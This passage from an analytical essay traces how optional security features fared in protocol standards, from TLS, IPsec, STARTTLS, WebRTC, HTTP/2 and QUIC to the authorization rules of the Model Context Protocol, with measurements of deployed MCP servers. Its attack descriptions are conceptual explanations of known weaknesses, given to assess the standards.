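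| 30 June 2026 | The Board denies the most recent appeal |
| 19 July 2026 | After a third last call, the chairs declare rough consensus |
| 13 August 2026 | The IETF-wide comment period closes, leaving the decision to the steering group |

Much of the argument was about procedure. Bernstein (2025) complained that the area directors who handled an early appeal had conflicts of interest and had refused to address the appeal's content. In *Complaint to IESG regarding a declaration of consensus* (Bernstein, 2026), he asked the steering group to confirm that it would try to resolve the matter, as its rules require. After the third last call, the chairs put support at "roughly 7/10" among established participants and people with demonstrated expertise. A European Commission official asked how they had reached that figure, and the chairs declined to release any further analysis. Ivezic thinks the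 group reached a defensible answer but criticizes the counting. The criticism is reasonable, because chairs who publish a number should be able to explain it, even though rough consensus doesn't require one.

Events late in the year strengthened the case for hybrids. *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that in October NIST confirmed that products with hybrid key exchange can pass its certification, so government buyers have less reason to insist on ML-KEM alone. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that on 2 December US agencies said AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some deployed cryptography. The agencies did not name the affected methods and saw no immediate, widespread threat. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published research on a lattice attack, but *iroh, the NSA and PQC* (dig, 2026) explains that the attack needs a quantum computer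 and far too much computation to be used against the standardized versions. Neither announcement gives a reason to think that ML-KEM is broken, but only a small group knows which methods are in doubt, so it is worth using 32 more bytes to depend on two methods instead of one.

### Why forward secrecy survived

The closed list mattered most for ordinary users. Once TLS 1.3 removed static RSA, two programs using that version could not agree to use it, and no attacker could force them to. A MUST in favour of Diffie-Hellman would have protected users less if static RSA had remained available, as bearer tokens did in OAuth.

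The group had removed static RSA from the drafts before the banks got involved, so the banks needed rough consensus to restore it. If the drafts had still contained it in 2016, the people who wanted to remove it would have needed that consensus, despite organized opposition from a large industry. The four years of work on TLS 1.3 therefore helped more because the group settled this question early than because everyone had time to object.

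The companies that wrote browsers and ran large websites wanted static RSA removed and lost little by it, since they could inspect traffic on their own servers. The burden fell on banks, hospitals and insurers, which had little influence over browsers. In this case, company interests favoured a protection. It would be harder to remove an option that the browser makers needed. Early data, which makes their pages faster, stayed in the standard despite its known weaknesses.

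The banks could also keep TLS 1.2 on their internal networks for years, and Kennedy's complaint was that they would "eventually" have to leave it. Being able to stay on TLS 1.2 made a refusal easier to accept, but it left static RSA in use where outsiders can't measure it.

The public argument exposed weak claims on both sides and put the reasons on record, but it probably did not decide the outcome. The ML-KEM draft received at least as much scrutiny, from equally qualified critics, and still advanced. Its supporters had products that already included the option and buyers who required it, whereas the banks were asking browser makers to accept something they did not want.

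## Optional protection in IPsec and email, and protocols with no unprotected mode

Browser makers wanted static RSA removed from TLS, and they controlled enough software to enforce its removal. Nobody had comparable control over email or over IPsec, which encrypts traffic between computers or whole networks. The IPsec standards allowed a dangerously incomplete form of encryption for more than twenty years, and many mail servers still fall back to plain text when the other side doesn't offer encryption. WebRTC, HTTP/2 and QUIC, which are newer protocols that browsers use, carry almost no unencrypted traffic on the public Web.

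### Encryption without an integrity check

IPsec protects the packets that make up Internet traffic, so it can cover every program on a computer, including programs whose authors never thought about security. Companies mostly use it for virtual private networks, which connect two offices across the public Internet. A gateway at each office encrypts outgoing packets and decrypts incoming ones, using the part of IPsec called the Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP).

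Encryption hides what a packet contains, and an integrity check detects whether anyone has changed it. For the check, the sender uses a secret key to compute a short value from the packet, and the receiver repeats the calculation. An administrator might think the check unnecessary, because someone who can't read a packet shouldn't be able to change it in a useful way. But ESP usually encrypted data in linked blocks. To recover a block, the receiver decrypts it and then compares the result, bit by bit, with the previous encrypted block, writing 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ. Here is an example with four-bit blocks:

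1. Decryption gives 0110, and the previous encrypted block is 1010. The message is therefore 1100.
2. An attacker changes the last bit of the previous encrypted block, which becomes 1011.
3. The receiver now gets 1101.

The attacker has changed a chosen bit of the message without knowing the key. An integrity check would have exposed the change, but without one the gateway accepts the altered packet and follows the delivery instructions it now contains.

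*Problem Areas for the IP Security Protocols* (Bellovin, July 1996) described several attacks on the first version of IPsec, in which the Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP) only encrypted and a separate protocol, the Authentication Header (AH), checked integrity. *IP Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)* (Kent and Atkinson, 1998) added an integrity check to ESP itself but made it optional. It cited Bellovin's paper and warned that encryption alone might not keep traffic confidential against an active attacker. It still required every product to support "NULL" authentication, which means no check, because two products negotiating an optional service need a way to agree to leave it out.

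Bellovin, who took part in the working group, gives its practical reasons for making integrity checks optional in a later set of slides, *The Evolution of IPsec*. Cryptography took a lot of computing power on the hardware of the time, and fast bulk transmissions such as video could tolerate an occasional wrong bit. An earlier US government protocol that the designers knew well had also made both services optional. The check also added 12 bytes to every packet, which matters for a voice call over a slow radio link. Bellovin now calls the lack of compulsory integrity checks a mistake, and he blames most of IPsec's early design errors on a shortage of cryptographic expertise in the group. Theorists had tried to warn the group, but they were less involved in its meetings.

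### Ferguson and Schneier on committees

*A Cryptographic Evaluation of IPsec* (Ferguson and Schneier, 2003) is a review of the 1998 standards, carried out in February 1999. The two cryptographers called IPsec a great disappointment, though still probably the best protocol of its kind. They mainly criticized its complexity. For example, two machines that only needed to authenticate packets could do so in four ways, with minor differences between them.

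Ferguson and Schneier blamed the committee process, in which each faction gets its own feature. They also gave a mathematical reason why this is worse for security than for other software. A system with n options, each with two settings, has n(n−1)/2 pairs of options that might interact badly, and 2^n possible configurations. Ten options make 45 pairs and 1,024 configurations, and twenty make 190 pairs and more than a million configurations. Ordinary testing finds features that don't work, but it rarely finds a combination that works and is insecure.

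They recommended removing AH and one of IPsec's two modes of operation, and making the integrity check in ESP compulsory. They predicted that many administrators would know they needed "encryption" and turn on only that.

The prediction was good, but Ferguson and Schneier's criticism of committees goes too far. An IETF working group also produced TLS 1.3, and that group removed options. Ferguson and Schneier preferred the way NIST chose the AES cipher, by inviting complete designs from small teams and picking one. NIST had the authority to reject the others, whereas the IPsec group could not choose between two rival designs, and an IETF area director decided for it. Ferguson and Schneier's own advice wasn't always sound. They wanted IPsec to compute the authentication code before encrypting, an order that later theoretical work found insecure in general.

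### The attacks of 2006 and 2007

Bellovin's attacks were hard to carry out, and some required accounts on both machines running IPsec. In their 2006 paper *Cryptography in Theory and Practice*, Paterson and Yau aimed for attacks that administrators could not dismiss. They attacked Linux gateways that used encryption without an integrity check, and recovered the complete contents of packets. One version of the attack, run 1,000 times, took an average of 1.34 seconds to produce the first readable data. A longer encryption key would not have helped, because the attack did not depend on finding the key.

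They also found online tutorials that showed how to set up IPsec this way. When a British government agency published an advisory about the attacks in May 2005, some vendors already knew of the problem and had tried to block the setting. Paterson and Yau wrote that other vendors were less well informed or less concerned.

The Linux attacks succeeded partly because Linux skipped a check that the standards required on decrypted packets. The requirement was in a different document from the description of ESP, with no explanation of why it mattered. A defender of the standards could still blame the programmers for skipping the check.

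*Attacking the IPsec Standards in Encryption-only Configurations* (Degabriele and Paterson, 2007) removed that defence with attacks that worked against products that followed the standards. After Bellovin's paper, the IETF had recommended that receivers inspect the padding at the end of each decrypted packet, and the new attacks relied on that inspection. Products that ignored the recommendation remained open to the older attacks or to variants of the new ones. Degabriele and Paterson found that the Linux code skipped the inspection and had a comment in its place calling it "Silly. :-)". Openswan and strongSwan, two other Linux products, did not let users select encryption alone in the normal way. But Cisco's online manual for a leading VPN product recommended encryption alone to customers who needed only confidentiality, because it was faster.

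### From MUST to MUST NOT

| Date | Encryption without an integrity check |
|---|---|
| November 1998 | Every product MUST support it |
| December 2005 | Products MAY support it |
| April 2007 | The list of required algorithms also changes from MUST to MAY |
| October 2017 | MUST NOT be used |

Kent (2005), in *IP Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)*, made the first change seven months after the British advisory, reducing support for encryption without integrity protection from a MUST to a MAY. Kent kept the option because it could be considerably faster and might still be safe if another layer of software checked integrity. Paterson and Yau's attacks contradict the second reason, since the gateway can leak a packet before any other layer examines it. The companion list of algorithms still required NULL authentication, so vendors could find both a MUST and a MAY for the same feature for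 sixteen months, until Manral (2007) corrected the inconsistency in *Cryptographic Algorithm Implementation Requirements for Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP) and Authentication Header*.

Wouters, Migault and colleagues (2017) banned encryption without authentication in *Cryptographic Algorithm Implementation Requirements and Usage Guidance for Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)*, writing that it "is not effective and MUST NOT be used". By then, newer ciphers that encrypt and check integrity in a single step had become common and were faster than performing the two steps separately, so the performance argument had mostly disappeared. Wouters and colleagues also explain that such changes tend to be slow because the IETF normally lowers a requirement in stages, so that products from different companies can keep connecting while their makers update them.

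The option to omit the integrity check lasted because vendors first had to offer it and later still could, and because customers didn't know what they were giving up. Compatibility is a weak excuse because a company usually sets up the gateways at both ends of its own network, and products had to support the check. An administrator could have turned it on without losing any connections.

### IPsec in IPv6

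The IETF originally required every device that used IPv6, the newer version of the Internet Protocol, to support IPsec. Many manufacturers ignored the requirement, and their devices worked anyway because almost nothing on the network depended on IPsec. Most applications that needed encryption used TLS.

*IPv6 Node Requirements* (Jankiewicz, Loughney and Narten, 2011) lowered the MUST to a SHOULD. This changed little in practice. In October 2015, a participant on a network operators' mailing list still insisted that a device without IPsec was not really IPv6, and Sander (2015) pointed out that the rule had changed almost four years earlier.

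### How mail servers fall back to plain text

Email originally travelled between servers unencrypted. In January 1999, Paul Hoffman's RFC 2487 added a command called STARTTLS, which lets two mail servers switch to an encrypted connection:

1. The sending server connects without encryption.
2. The receiving server answers with a list of the features it supports, including STARTTLS.
3. The sending server asks to start TLS, and the two encrypt everything after that.
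4. If STARTTLS is not on the list, the sending server normally delivers the message in plain text.

The list in step 2 is unprotected, so anyone who controls the connection can delete STARTTLS from it. Each server then treats the other as unable to encrypt. Hoffman described this attack in the standard and suggested that senders record which servers had offered encryption before. But he said that a public mail server MUST NOT require STARTTLS for mail addressed to its own users, because this would have cut it off from most of the world's mail. The 2002 revision of the standard kept the rule.

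Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) measured the result in *Neither Snow Nor Rain Nor MITM*, using data from the mail servers of the million most popular domains and more than a year of Gmail's connections with other providers. About 82% of the servers supported STARTTLS, but only 35% were set up so that a sender could verify their identity. By April 2015, around 60% of the mail reaching Gmail from other providers was encrypted, as was 80% of the mail going out. In seven countries, network interference caused more than 20% of the messages sent to Gmail to arrive in plain text, including 96% of those from Tunisia. Some of the interference came from firewalls that removed commands they didn't recognize, rather than from deliberate spying, but it left the messages just as readable.

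Email encryption has become much more common. According to Google's public statistics, more than 90% of mail between Gmail and other providers has been encrypted in both directions since the early 2020s. Google helped by showing users when encryption was missing. In February 2016, Gmail began to display a broken red padlock on messages to or from providers that didn't encrypt, and Google reported that encrypted incoming mail rose by 25% in the next 44 days. However, the statistics include many connections that would have gone ahead in plain text if someone had interfered.

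### MTA-STS

The main repair is MTA-STS, which engineers from Google, Yahoo, Microsoft, Comcast and other companies developed. The IETF published it in September 2018. It lets a domain announce that senders should refuse to fall back:

1. The domain's owner puts a policy file on a secure website. The file lists the domain's mail servers and says that encryption is compulsory. A record in the domain name system tells senders that the policy exists.
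2. A sending server downloads the file and stores it for the period the owner has chosen, often several weeks.
3. During that time, it delivers mail only to the listed servers, over TLS and with a valid certificate. If this fails, it holds the message and tries again later.

An attacker who deletes STARTTLS can now delay a message but can't read it. The sender's first contact with a domain is still vulnerable, because an attacker who hides the policy then leaves the sender with nothing to enforce. Both sides also have to opt in. Gmail started enforcing other domains' policies in April 2019, but most small domains have never published one. An alternative called DANE, which the IETF published for email in October 2015, also protects first contact, but it requires digitally signed domain name records, which many domains don't have.

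| | IPsec encryption without integrity | Plain-text fallback in email |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness public | July 1996 | January 1999, in the STARTTLS standard itself |
| Standard changes | December 2005: support no longer compulsory; October 2017: banned | October 2015 and September 2018: ways to refuse the fallback; no ban |
| Major products refuse it | No common date; some vendors had blocked it by 2005 | No common date; Gmail's rules for senders have required TLS since February 2024 |

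It took 21 years and three months to ban the weak IPsec mode, and 19 years and eight months for email to get MTA-STS, which protects only those who choose to use it.

### The case for partial protection

Viktor Dukhovni defended this kind of fallback in *Opportunistic Security* (2014), published as RFC 7435. He argued that if a protocol requires full protection with every partner, operators who can't provide it will turn protection off. Software should instead treat plain text as the starting point, encrypt whenever the other side can, and verify identity where possible. He added that an explicit policy requiring more protection must take precedence, and that software must not present a connection to users as secure when its protection is only opportunistic.

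Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 help explain the argument. They had revealed surveillance on a scale that depended on unencrypted traffic being easy to collect. Encryption, even without verified identity, means a spy has to interfere with each connection, which takes more effort and leaves traces.

Gmail's statistics support Dukhovni's argument. A 1999 rule requiring mail servers to either encrypt mail or refuse it would have failed, because almost nobody could have complied. The later growth in encryption came from servers that could adopt it without losing mail. Tunisia shows the limit of optional encryption, since whoever controls a country's connections can interfere with all of them at once.

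His argument doesn't justify the weak IPsec setting, which, as Kent acknowledged, generally protects only against passive eavesdroppers. The alternative to imperfect encryption in email was usually no encryption, but the two IPsec gateways could have used the same encryption with an integrity check that both already supported.

### WebRTC

WebRTC lets browsers make voice and video calls without extra software. Google released its code in 2011, and the IETF and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) developed the standards. Earlier Internet telephone systems usually treated encrypting audio and video as optional, and many companies left it off. Eric Rescorla's security architecture for WebRTC, published as RFC 8827 in January 2021, forbids browsers to send unencrypted audio or video in any call.

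The main dispute was over how to exchange keys. Telephone companies already used a method called SDES, which puts the key in the messages that set up the call. SDES would have made it easier to connect to existing equipment, but it would also have let the website arranging the call read the key. With the alternative, DTLS-SRTP, the two ends agree on a key directly. At a meeting in Berlin in the summer of 2013, the working group decided that browsers must not support SDES.

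Browser makers could insist on encryption because calling services had no other way to reach people through their browsers. Telephone companies bore much of the cost because they needed gateways to convert calls between browsers and older phones. Even with encryption, group calls usually pass through a server that decrypts them, and a dishonest calling site can intercept calls unless the participants verify each other's keys.

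### HTTP/2

Browsers use the HTTP protocol to request web pages. Its second version, HTTP/2, loads pages faster by sending many requests over one connection. In November 2013 Mark Nottingham, who chaired the working group, proposed that HTTP/2 be used on the open Internet only for https:// addresses, which use encrypted connections. Operators of proxies and small devices objected, and the group didn't reach consensus. The standard, published in May 2015, therefore defines both encrypted and unencrypted forms.

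Firefox, Chrome and the other major browsers supported only the encrypted form of the faster protocol, so a website had to get a certificate to use it. The browser makers did this partly for security and partly because old network equipment often mishandled unfamiliar plain-text traffic but let encrypted traffic through.

Poul-Henning Kamp, who wrote a widely used program for speeding up websites, accused the browser makers of forcing a political agenda on everyone else. His *HTTP/2.0 — The IETF is Phoning It In* (2015) gives the example of a local government that has to send emergency information to every phone in the area and has no use for the extra work of encryption. The objection about cost weakened considerably when the non-profit Let's Encrypt began offering free certificates in December 2015. Kamp's objection about power is harder to answer, because a handful of companies settled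 a question on which the working group had failed to agree, and site owners had no vote.

The plain-text form is still in use between servers inside data centres, where no browser is involved.

### QUIC

QUIC replaces TCP, the older protocol that delivers data reliably and in order. Google began testing it between Chrome and its own servers around 2013, and the IETF published a revised version in May 2021. The IETF version includes the TLS 1.3 handshake and has no unencrypted mode. It also encrypts most of the delivery information, such as packet numbers, that TCP leaves readable. This keeps network equipment from coming to depend on those details, so the designers can change them later.

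*The QUIC Transport Protocol* (Langley et al., 2017) reports that serving Google's traffic over QUIC initially took about 3.5 times as much processing as TLS over TCP, which Google later reduced to about twice as much. Encryption accounted for only part of the difference, and Google could accept the extra processing because its pages and videos loaded faster.

Network operators also lost the delivery information they had used to find faults. They asked for a single visible bit that changes regularly so that they could estimate delays, and the working group agreed to include it as an option. In 2020, Nick Banks of Microsoft proposed a way to turn off most of QUIC's encryption inside data centres, where the owner may not want to use processing power on it. The working group did not adopt the proposal. Microsoft could still add the feature to its own software for use between machines it controlled,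 but those machines can't use it with an ordinary browser.

### Options and gatekeepers

HTTP/2 and IPv6 are the most useful cases for separating the effect of a standard's wording from the effect of companies that can make others use protection. In both cases, whether such a company enforced protection mattered more than the wording. The HTTP/2 standard includes an unprotected mode, but ordinary users never encounter it because browser makers refused to build it. Every IPv6 device was supposed to include IPsec, but many lacked it because no company with influence over the others refused to connect to them.

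One objection is that WebRTC, HTTP/2 and QUIC were new. A website that couldn't use HTTP/2 still worked over the older version, so browser makers could be strict without losing users. STARTTLS had to work with millions of existing mail servers. That constraint explains much of the difference between email and the newer protocols, but not the history of IPsec, which was also new when its designers made integrity optional.

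A gatekeeper also needs a reason to act. Cisco was large enough to influence how companies set up IPsec, but it recommended the weak setting in its manual because that setting was faster. Google could have saved Token Binding, which ties a login to a key, but removed it from Chrome. Browser makers, by contrast, wanted encryption in HTTP/2 and QUIC partly for their own benefit, because it got their traffic past faulty network equipment.

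Removing the option still helps, especially when the protection is part of how the protocol works. A device without IPsec could still use IPv6, but a program that leaves out QUIC's encryption can't connect to any standard server. Once such a protocol has spread, nobody has to enforce the requirement. The requirement also applies where no gatekeeper does, such as inside data centres, where HTTP/2 is used in plain text. But somebody has to get the strict protocol adopted first, and for QUIC that was a company that controlled both a leading browser and some of the busiest servers on the Web.

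## The authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. Before MCP, the maker of an assistant had to write separate code for every calendar, database or payment service. With MCP, a calendar company can run an MCP server that offers tools such as "find a free evening", and any assistant with an MCP client can call them. Some servers run on the user's computer, and others run remotely on the Web.

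Like QUIC, MCP was new and had one company behind it, so its designers could have required authorization without cutting off existing users. Instead, they left it out of the first version, added it as an option less than five months later, and have kept it optional through three more revisions.

### How a client gets a token

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the current text, dates from 28 July and builds on OAuth 2.1, the unfinished consolidation of OAuth. In OAuth's terms, the MCP server is the service that holds the calendar. When an assistant first connects to a remote calendar that requires permission, it goes through these steps:

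1. The client sends a request without a token. The calendar server refuses it, usually with a pointer to a file that describes the server.
2. The client reads the file, which lists one or more authorization servers, and picks one.
3. The client fetches a second file from the authorization server, with its addresses and features. The file also contains the authorization server's official name, called the issuer. If the issuer is not the one the client was looking for, the client must discard the file. It must also stop if the file doesn't show support for PKCE.
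4. The client presents a client ID, by which the authorization server will know it, or obtains one.
5. The client creates a PKCE secret, makes a note of the issuer and opens the user's browser at the authorization server. Its request contains the secret's fingerprint, the scopes it wants and the address of the calendar server.
6. The user signs in and agrees. The browser returns to the client with a temporary code and, if the authorization server supports this, the issuer's name.
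7. The client compares that name with its note. If they match, it exchanges the code and the secret for an access token, and names the calendar server again.
8. The client attaches the token to every request, and the calendar server checks that the token is meant for it.

An ordinary application could skip the first three steps, because its developers know which service it will use and can write the addresses into the program. An assistant may have to connect to a server that the user has just added. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol, explains that the files let an agent find out where to ask for permission without guessing. But the MCP server provides the first file itself, so a malicious server can name any authorization server.

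### The versions of November 2024 and March 2025

Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2024), part of the first version, says that authentication and authorization are "not currently part of the core MCP specification" and that clients and servers "MAY negotiate" their own methods. The designers started this way because, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, they originally had in mind a single application talking to a program on the same computer, which outsiders can't reach over the network.

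The omission still did harm. Skverer (2025) recalls in *State of MCP Server Security 2025* that nearly all the early sample servers used credentials that never expired, such as GitHub personal access tokens or a database username and password. The official examples later improved, but thousands of developers had already copied the pattern.

The 26 March revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced OAuth but made authorization "OPTIONAL for MCP implementations". It recommended, with a SHOULD, that remote servers offering authorization follow the new rules. Those that did had to implement OAuth 2.1, and PKCE was "REQUIRED for all clients". Because OAuth 2.1 omits the implicit grant and the password method, MCP never had either.

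The March rules had two serious weaknesses. Their main example assumed that the MCP server would also be the authorization server, so the developer of a small tool might have had to build a system for signing users in and issuing tokens. The rules also had no explicit requirement for audience restriction, although in February 2020 the IETF had published RFC 8707, which defines a way to request it.

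### Audience restriction in June 2025

The next revision, on 18 June, dealt with both weaknesses. Parecki (2025), an editor of OAuth 2.1, wrote that day that MCP servers no longer had to issue tokens or sign users in, because a separate authorization server would do this. An MCP server now had to publish the file from step 2, in a format that the IETF had standardized only that April.

Under the new Model Context Protocol (2025) text, clients MUST name the server they want a token for, and servers MUST check that each token was issued for them. The list of changes in Model Context Protocol (2025) gives the reason: "to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens". Suppose a user adds a restaurant-review server that turns out to be dishonest:

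1. The review server's file names the calendar company's authorization server.
2. The client sends the user there. The user sees a familiar sign-in page and agrees.
3. The client receives a token and presents it to the review server.
4. Without audience restriction, the review server can use the token to open the calendar.

Under the June rules, the client tells the authorization server in step 2 that the token is for the review server. The authorization server can refuse to issue the token, or it can write the review server's address into it, in which case the calendar rejects the token.

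Audience restriction is stronger in MCP than in the IETF's OAuth advice, where it is a SHOULD. However, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) says that it works only "when the Authorization Server supports the capability". Clients must send the MCP server's address even to an authorization server that ignores it. An MCP server that can't get tokens naming it as their audience then has to reject all requests or break the rule, and a developer who wants a working product may well break it.

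The June text also banned token passthrough, in which an MCP server forwards the client's token to another service. A booking server that needs access to the calendar has to get its own token from the calendar's authorization server.

### Client registration

Step 4 of the sequence caused the most trouble. In traditional OAuth, a developer registers each client with each authorization server in advance, often by filling in a form. Registering 100 assistants with each of 1,000 authorization servers would take 100,000 registrations.

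The March and June 2025 revisions of MCP recommended Dynamic Client Registration (a SHOULD) but didn't require it. The client sends its name and return addresses to the authorization server, which immediately replies with a new client ID. This makes connecting easy, but any program can register under the name of a well-known assistant, and the authorization server has no evidence that the name is false. Each installation may also get a different ID, so blocking one copy of a bad client may not block the others.

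*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* found flaws related to dynamic registration in 96.6% of the 119 servers it tested. The researchers selected only servers that offered dynamic registration, so the figure doesn't apply to all MCP servers.

The 25 November revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) reduced dynamic registration to a MAY and recommended Client ID Metadata Documents instead. The client's maker puts a file on its website listing the client's name and return addresses, and the file's web address serves as the client ID. The authorization server downloads the file, checks that the web address given inside matches the file's own, and compares the return address in the request with those listed. A stranger can't put a file on the maker's website, so the ID is evidence of who made the client.

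The change also affects who decides which clients may connect. With advance registration, the authorization server's operator approves each client, which favours companies that already have a relationship with that operator. Dynamic registration gives most of the control to the client, unless the operator adds restrictions. With metadata documents, each maker controls its client's description, and the operator can accept or refuse clients by domain. The proposal for the change describes "open servers" that accept any client and "protected servers" that accept only clients from trusted domains. If most large services ran protected servers, a new assistant would again need their approval, even though the standard requires no registration.

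Metadata documents are less effective at preventing impersonation of desktop programs. These programs often receive the authorization code at an address on the user's computer. A hostile program on the same computer could present a well-known assistant's ID and collect the code at that address. According to the Model Context Protocol, the documents alone can't prevent this. Authorization servers MUST show the user the host name of the return address and SHOULD add a warning if all of the program's return addresses are on the local computer. A legitimate desktop assistant would trigger the same warning, so users may learn to ignore it.

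### Issuer checks and deprecation in July 2026

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the changes between the November 2025 and July 2026 revisions. Most of the major changes concern how clients and servers exchange messages, but several minor ones tighten authorization.

The most important of these is the issuer check in step 7. It addresses the mix-up attack, in which a client sends an honest authorization server's code to a dishonest one. According to Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening*, those who wrote the change considered the attack more common in MCP because one client connects to many servers.

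If a response contains the issuer's name, clients now MUST compare it with the name they recorded, but authorization servers only SHOULD include it. When the name is missing, the client must reject the response if the server has announced that it always includes one; otherwise, the client proceeds. The check therefore doesn't protect an honest authorization server that hasn't added the feature. The Model Context Protocol states that a future revision is expected to change the SHOULD to a MUST.

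Under another new rule, clients that store credentials from registration MUST keep them separately for each issuer and MUST NOT use one issuer's credentials with another. If an MCP server switches to a different authorization server, the client has to register again.

The July text also marks dynamic registration as deprecated, which means new products SHOULD NOT adopt it. Clients may still fall back to it when an authorization server doesn't support metadata documents. The risk comes from authorization servers that still offer dynamic registration. An outsider can't force the fallback by deleting an item from the server's list of features, as they can with STARTTLS in email, because the list travels over an encrypted connection that identifies the server.

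### What remains optional

The July 2026 text of the Model Context Protocol still contains the sentence "Authorization is OPTIONAL for MCP implementations", as did the working draft at the end of October.

There is a reasonable case for making authorization optional. A server that publishes weather forecasts or software manuals has nothing to protect, and making people sign in would tell its owner who they are. But the maintainers could have required authorization for any remote server that holds private data or can change something. Under the current text, a server that lets strangers delete customer records still conforms.

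Compatibility doesn't fully explain why the maintainers kept the sentence, because in the same revision they removed the opening handshake and the sessions that existing products relied on. Descope's *What the July 2026 MCP Revision Means for Identity* calls it the first revision to ship breaking changes. The maintainers were evidently willing to break existing software to make remote servers easier to run.

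Local servers SHOULD NOT follow the authorization rules and should instead take their credentials "from the environment", which usually means settings that the user or the assistant passes to the program when it starts. An OAuth exchange between two programs on one computer would add little, since the local server already runs with the user's permissions. However, many local servers use those credentials to reach remote services, so a static key to a company's customer database may sit in a settings file on an employee's laptop. According to Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026), the November revision asks for the user's explicit consent before a client installs or runs a local server, which helps against unwanted programs but does not limit the key.

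The July 2026 authorization rules require clients to send tokens in the bearer format and do not mention sender-constrained tokens. The rules against theft concern secure storage and short lifetimes. A company could still add DPoP to its own client and server, but it couldn't expect anyone else's client to support it.

### Enterprise-managed authorization

MCP also has optional extensions for authorization. The November 2025 update brought one for employers, called enterprise-managed authorization, which uses a method known as Cross App Access. The employer's identity provider, the system through which staff sign in to their work applications, makes the decision that the user would otherwise make on a consent page:

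1. An employee signs in to the assistant through the identity provider.
2. The assistant asks the identity provider for a signed statement addressed to the calendar's authorization server.
3. The identity provider checks whether company policy allows this employee to use this assistant with this calendar. If so, it issues the statement.
4. The assistant exchanges the statement for an access token at the calendar's authorization server. The employee sees no consent page.

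Auth0 describes this as a shift of authorization "from the individual to the organization". An administrator can block a dangerous server for the whole company, so nobody can trick an employee into approving it. When someone leaves, the company can centrally stop new tokens from being issued for them. But employees lose their say over which programs read their work mail, and if an administrator approves too much, the approval applies to everyone.

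Identity providers also gain a central position. Okta, which owns Auth0, sells identity systems and has promoted Cross App Access, so Auth0 has a commercial interest in the method as well as experience with the problem. The extension does not help private users, who have no employer to set a policy.

### The 2026 rules and the six properties

The scores below apply to a remote server that uses authorization and follows the July 2026 text. A server that omits authorization gets none of these protections from MCP.

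| Property | What the rules require | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A stolen credential is useless | Bearer tokens; short lifetimes are a SHOULD | Not met |
| A credential works at one service only | Clients MUST name the server and servers MUST check the token | Mostly met, but depends on the authorization server |
| Authority is minimal and only narrows | Clients SHOULD ask only for what they need; no rule on delegation between agents | Partly met |
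| A person approves the actual action | The user agrees to scopes, not to single actions | Not met |
| The user can withdraw permission with effect | No deadline for stopping existing tokens | Weakly met, through short lifetimes |
| A record shows who acted for whom | No duty to keep one; clients SHOULD send their own name with each request | Not met |

Permissions tend to grow over time. According to the November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol, general-purpose clients usually know too little about a service to choose between scopes, the permissions a client can request. If the server doesn't specify which scopes are needed, the client requests every scope on the server's published list, which is supposed to contain only basic ones.

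When the client later needs more scopes, it SHOULD request them together with the old ones. An assistant that starts by reading the calendar, then adds an event, then cancels one may end up with a single token for all three. This avoids repeated consent pages, but anyone who steals the last token gets all the access the user has granted so far.

The ban on token passthrough helps with delegation, because a booking server can't reuse the assistant's token elsewhere. But no rule requires the booking server's own token to be narrower than the assistant's. The fourth score might be slightly better if it covered the rest of MCP, since another part of the protocol recommends human confirmation but doesn't require it.

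### What deployed servers do

The often-quoted figure that 8.5% of MCP servers use OAuth comes from Skverer, who published it for the security company Astrix in October 2025. Skverer's team downloaded README files, which explain how to install and use a program, from 5,205 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and used a language model to classify the credentials mentioned in them. About 53% of servers relied on static keys or access tokens, and 26.4% were classified as "unknown". Skverer acknowledged that the model may have had trouble with the classification.

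The 8.5% is a poor measure of whether MCP's rules are working. The study didn't test any running servers, and it weighted all projects equally, regardless of how many users they had. It also included programs meant to run locally, which, under the specification, should not use its OAuth rules. The study is better evidence of how developers handle keys. In 79% of cases, API keys reached the program through environment variables, the method MCP recommends for local servers.

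*A First Measurement Study*, from May 2026, measured live remote servers. The researchers searched FOFA and Shodan, two databases of Internet-connected machines, and found 28,715 candidates. They sent each one an MCP greeting and kept the 7,973 that answered correctly. They checked 100 of these by hand and found one false match.

Of the 7,973 servers, 40.55% required no authentication, 29.00% used a static token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth. OAuth servers made up 51% of those with any protection. Most of the unprotected servers that the researchers examined were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. However, one server that its owner had meant for internal use gave anyone access to more than 5,000 of a company's internal records, including customers' names, addresses and telephone numbers.

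Other studies found very different numbers, mostly because they measured different things. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) found that 91.8% of 414 servers lacked OAuth in July 2026. The sample included only servers that Padilla could actively test, which probably excluded many well-protected ones. A server without OAuth may also still require a key.

The security company Wiz connected to exposed MCP servers without credentials. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* reports that about 70% listed all their tools and about 42% returned real data when a tool was called. The difference matters because a server can safely list its tools if it does not run them for callers without credentials.

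In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) collected 179 addresses from two public registries and could reach 76 of them. The data date from June 2025.

| Study | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skverer, October 2025 | 5,205 GitHub projects | A language model read the README files | 53% static credentials, 8.5% OAuth, 26.4% unknown |
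| *A First Measurement Study*, May 2026 | 7,973 live remote servers | Search databases, then an MCP greeting | 40.55% no authentication, 29.00% static, 30.45% OAuth |
| Padilla, July 2026 | 414 live servers | Active security tests | 91.8% without OAuth |
| Wiz, undated | Exposed servers in cloud systems | Requests without credentials | About 70% listed their tools |
| Sohail, data from June 2025 | 76 reachable servers in two registries | Requests without credentials | 83% asked for credentials, 9% were open, 8% failed |

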